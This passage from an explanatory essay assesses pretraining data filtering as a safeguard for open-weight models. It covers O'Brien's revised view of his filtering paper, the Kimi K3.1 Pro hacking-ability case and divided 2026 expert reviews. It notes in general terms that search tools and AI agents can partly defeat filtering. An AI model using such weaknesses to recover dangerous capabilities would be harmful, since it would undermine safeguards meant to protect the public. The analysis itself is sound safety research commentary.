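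Developers cannot monitor copies of an open-weight model that other people run on their own computers, so the critics are wrong to assume a choice between filtering and monitoring for these models. Filtering may still be better than the other safeguards available, even if search tools partly defeat it, but that would be little evidence that it makes the release safe.

### O'Brien's reassessment

In autumn 2026, after Moonshot's announcement, O'Brien wrote that he was somewhat worried his work on *Deep Ignorance* had painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering. The paper reported the weaknesses but mainly presented the work as a demonstration of what filtering could do. In hindsight, he would have emphasised that filtering prevents learning but is still insufficient for open-weight models.

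His view of search had changed the most. He now thought that his team's footnote about people reading papers without a model's help reflected the chatbots of 2025. He wrote that he knows how to program but still gained enormously from a group of AI agents that ran his experiments around the clock. By analogy, someone who can find and understand a paper might still benefit greatly from a model that can act on it.

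O'Brien's experience is one person's impression of help with programming, so it can't show how much an agent would help with a biological weapon. He also didn't report any new test of the filtered models. A weakness that his team had already measured has changed only in importance.

He also feared that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution. He thought a robust solution would have to stop an open-weight model from reasoning about dangerous material as well as from learning it. Aggressive filtering might work for a time, but he did not expect it to keep working as models improved. He called on open-weight developers to invest in tamper resistance immediately, because progress depended on scientific advances and not just on scaling up known methods.

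Others questioned whether companies were relying on filtering at all, because few open-weight developers had said much about it. One critic thought firms that advertise filtering usually release weak models that hardly matter. O'Brien's counterexample was Kimi K3.1 Pro, a capable model whose announcement led to headlines about reduced hacking ability, although the reduction on Moonshot's own test was small.

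Expert reviews from 2026 are also divided. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is more favourable, concluding that changes to pretraining data can build strong safeguards against harmful capabilities and propensities. The difficulties it lists are practical ones, since experiments are expensive, prone to error and slow to produce results. In support of curating data, it cites O'Brien and colleagues' biology experiment and Tice and colleagues' work on text about AI. O'Brien now describes the biology experiment more cautiously, and Tice and colleagues' work did not test durability.

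*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) is more doubtful that developers can control safety at the source. In established industries, engineers choose a protection partly by estimating beforehand how well it will work. Developers who filter a corpus can't yet make that estimate with any confidence, because nobody understands well enough how training data produces a model's abilities. Moonshot's engineers, for instance, discovered their model's hacking skill only after general training had produced it.
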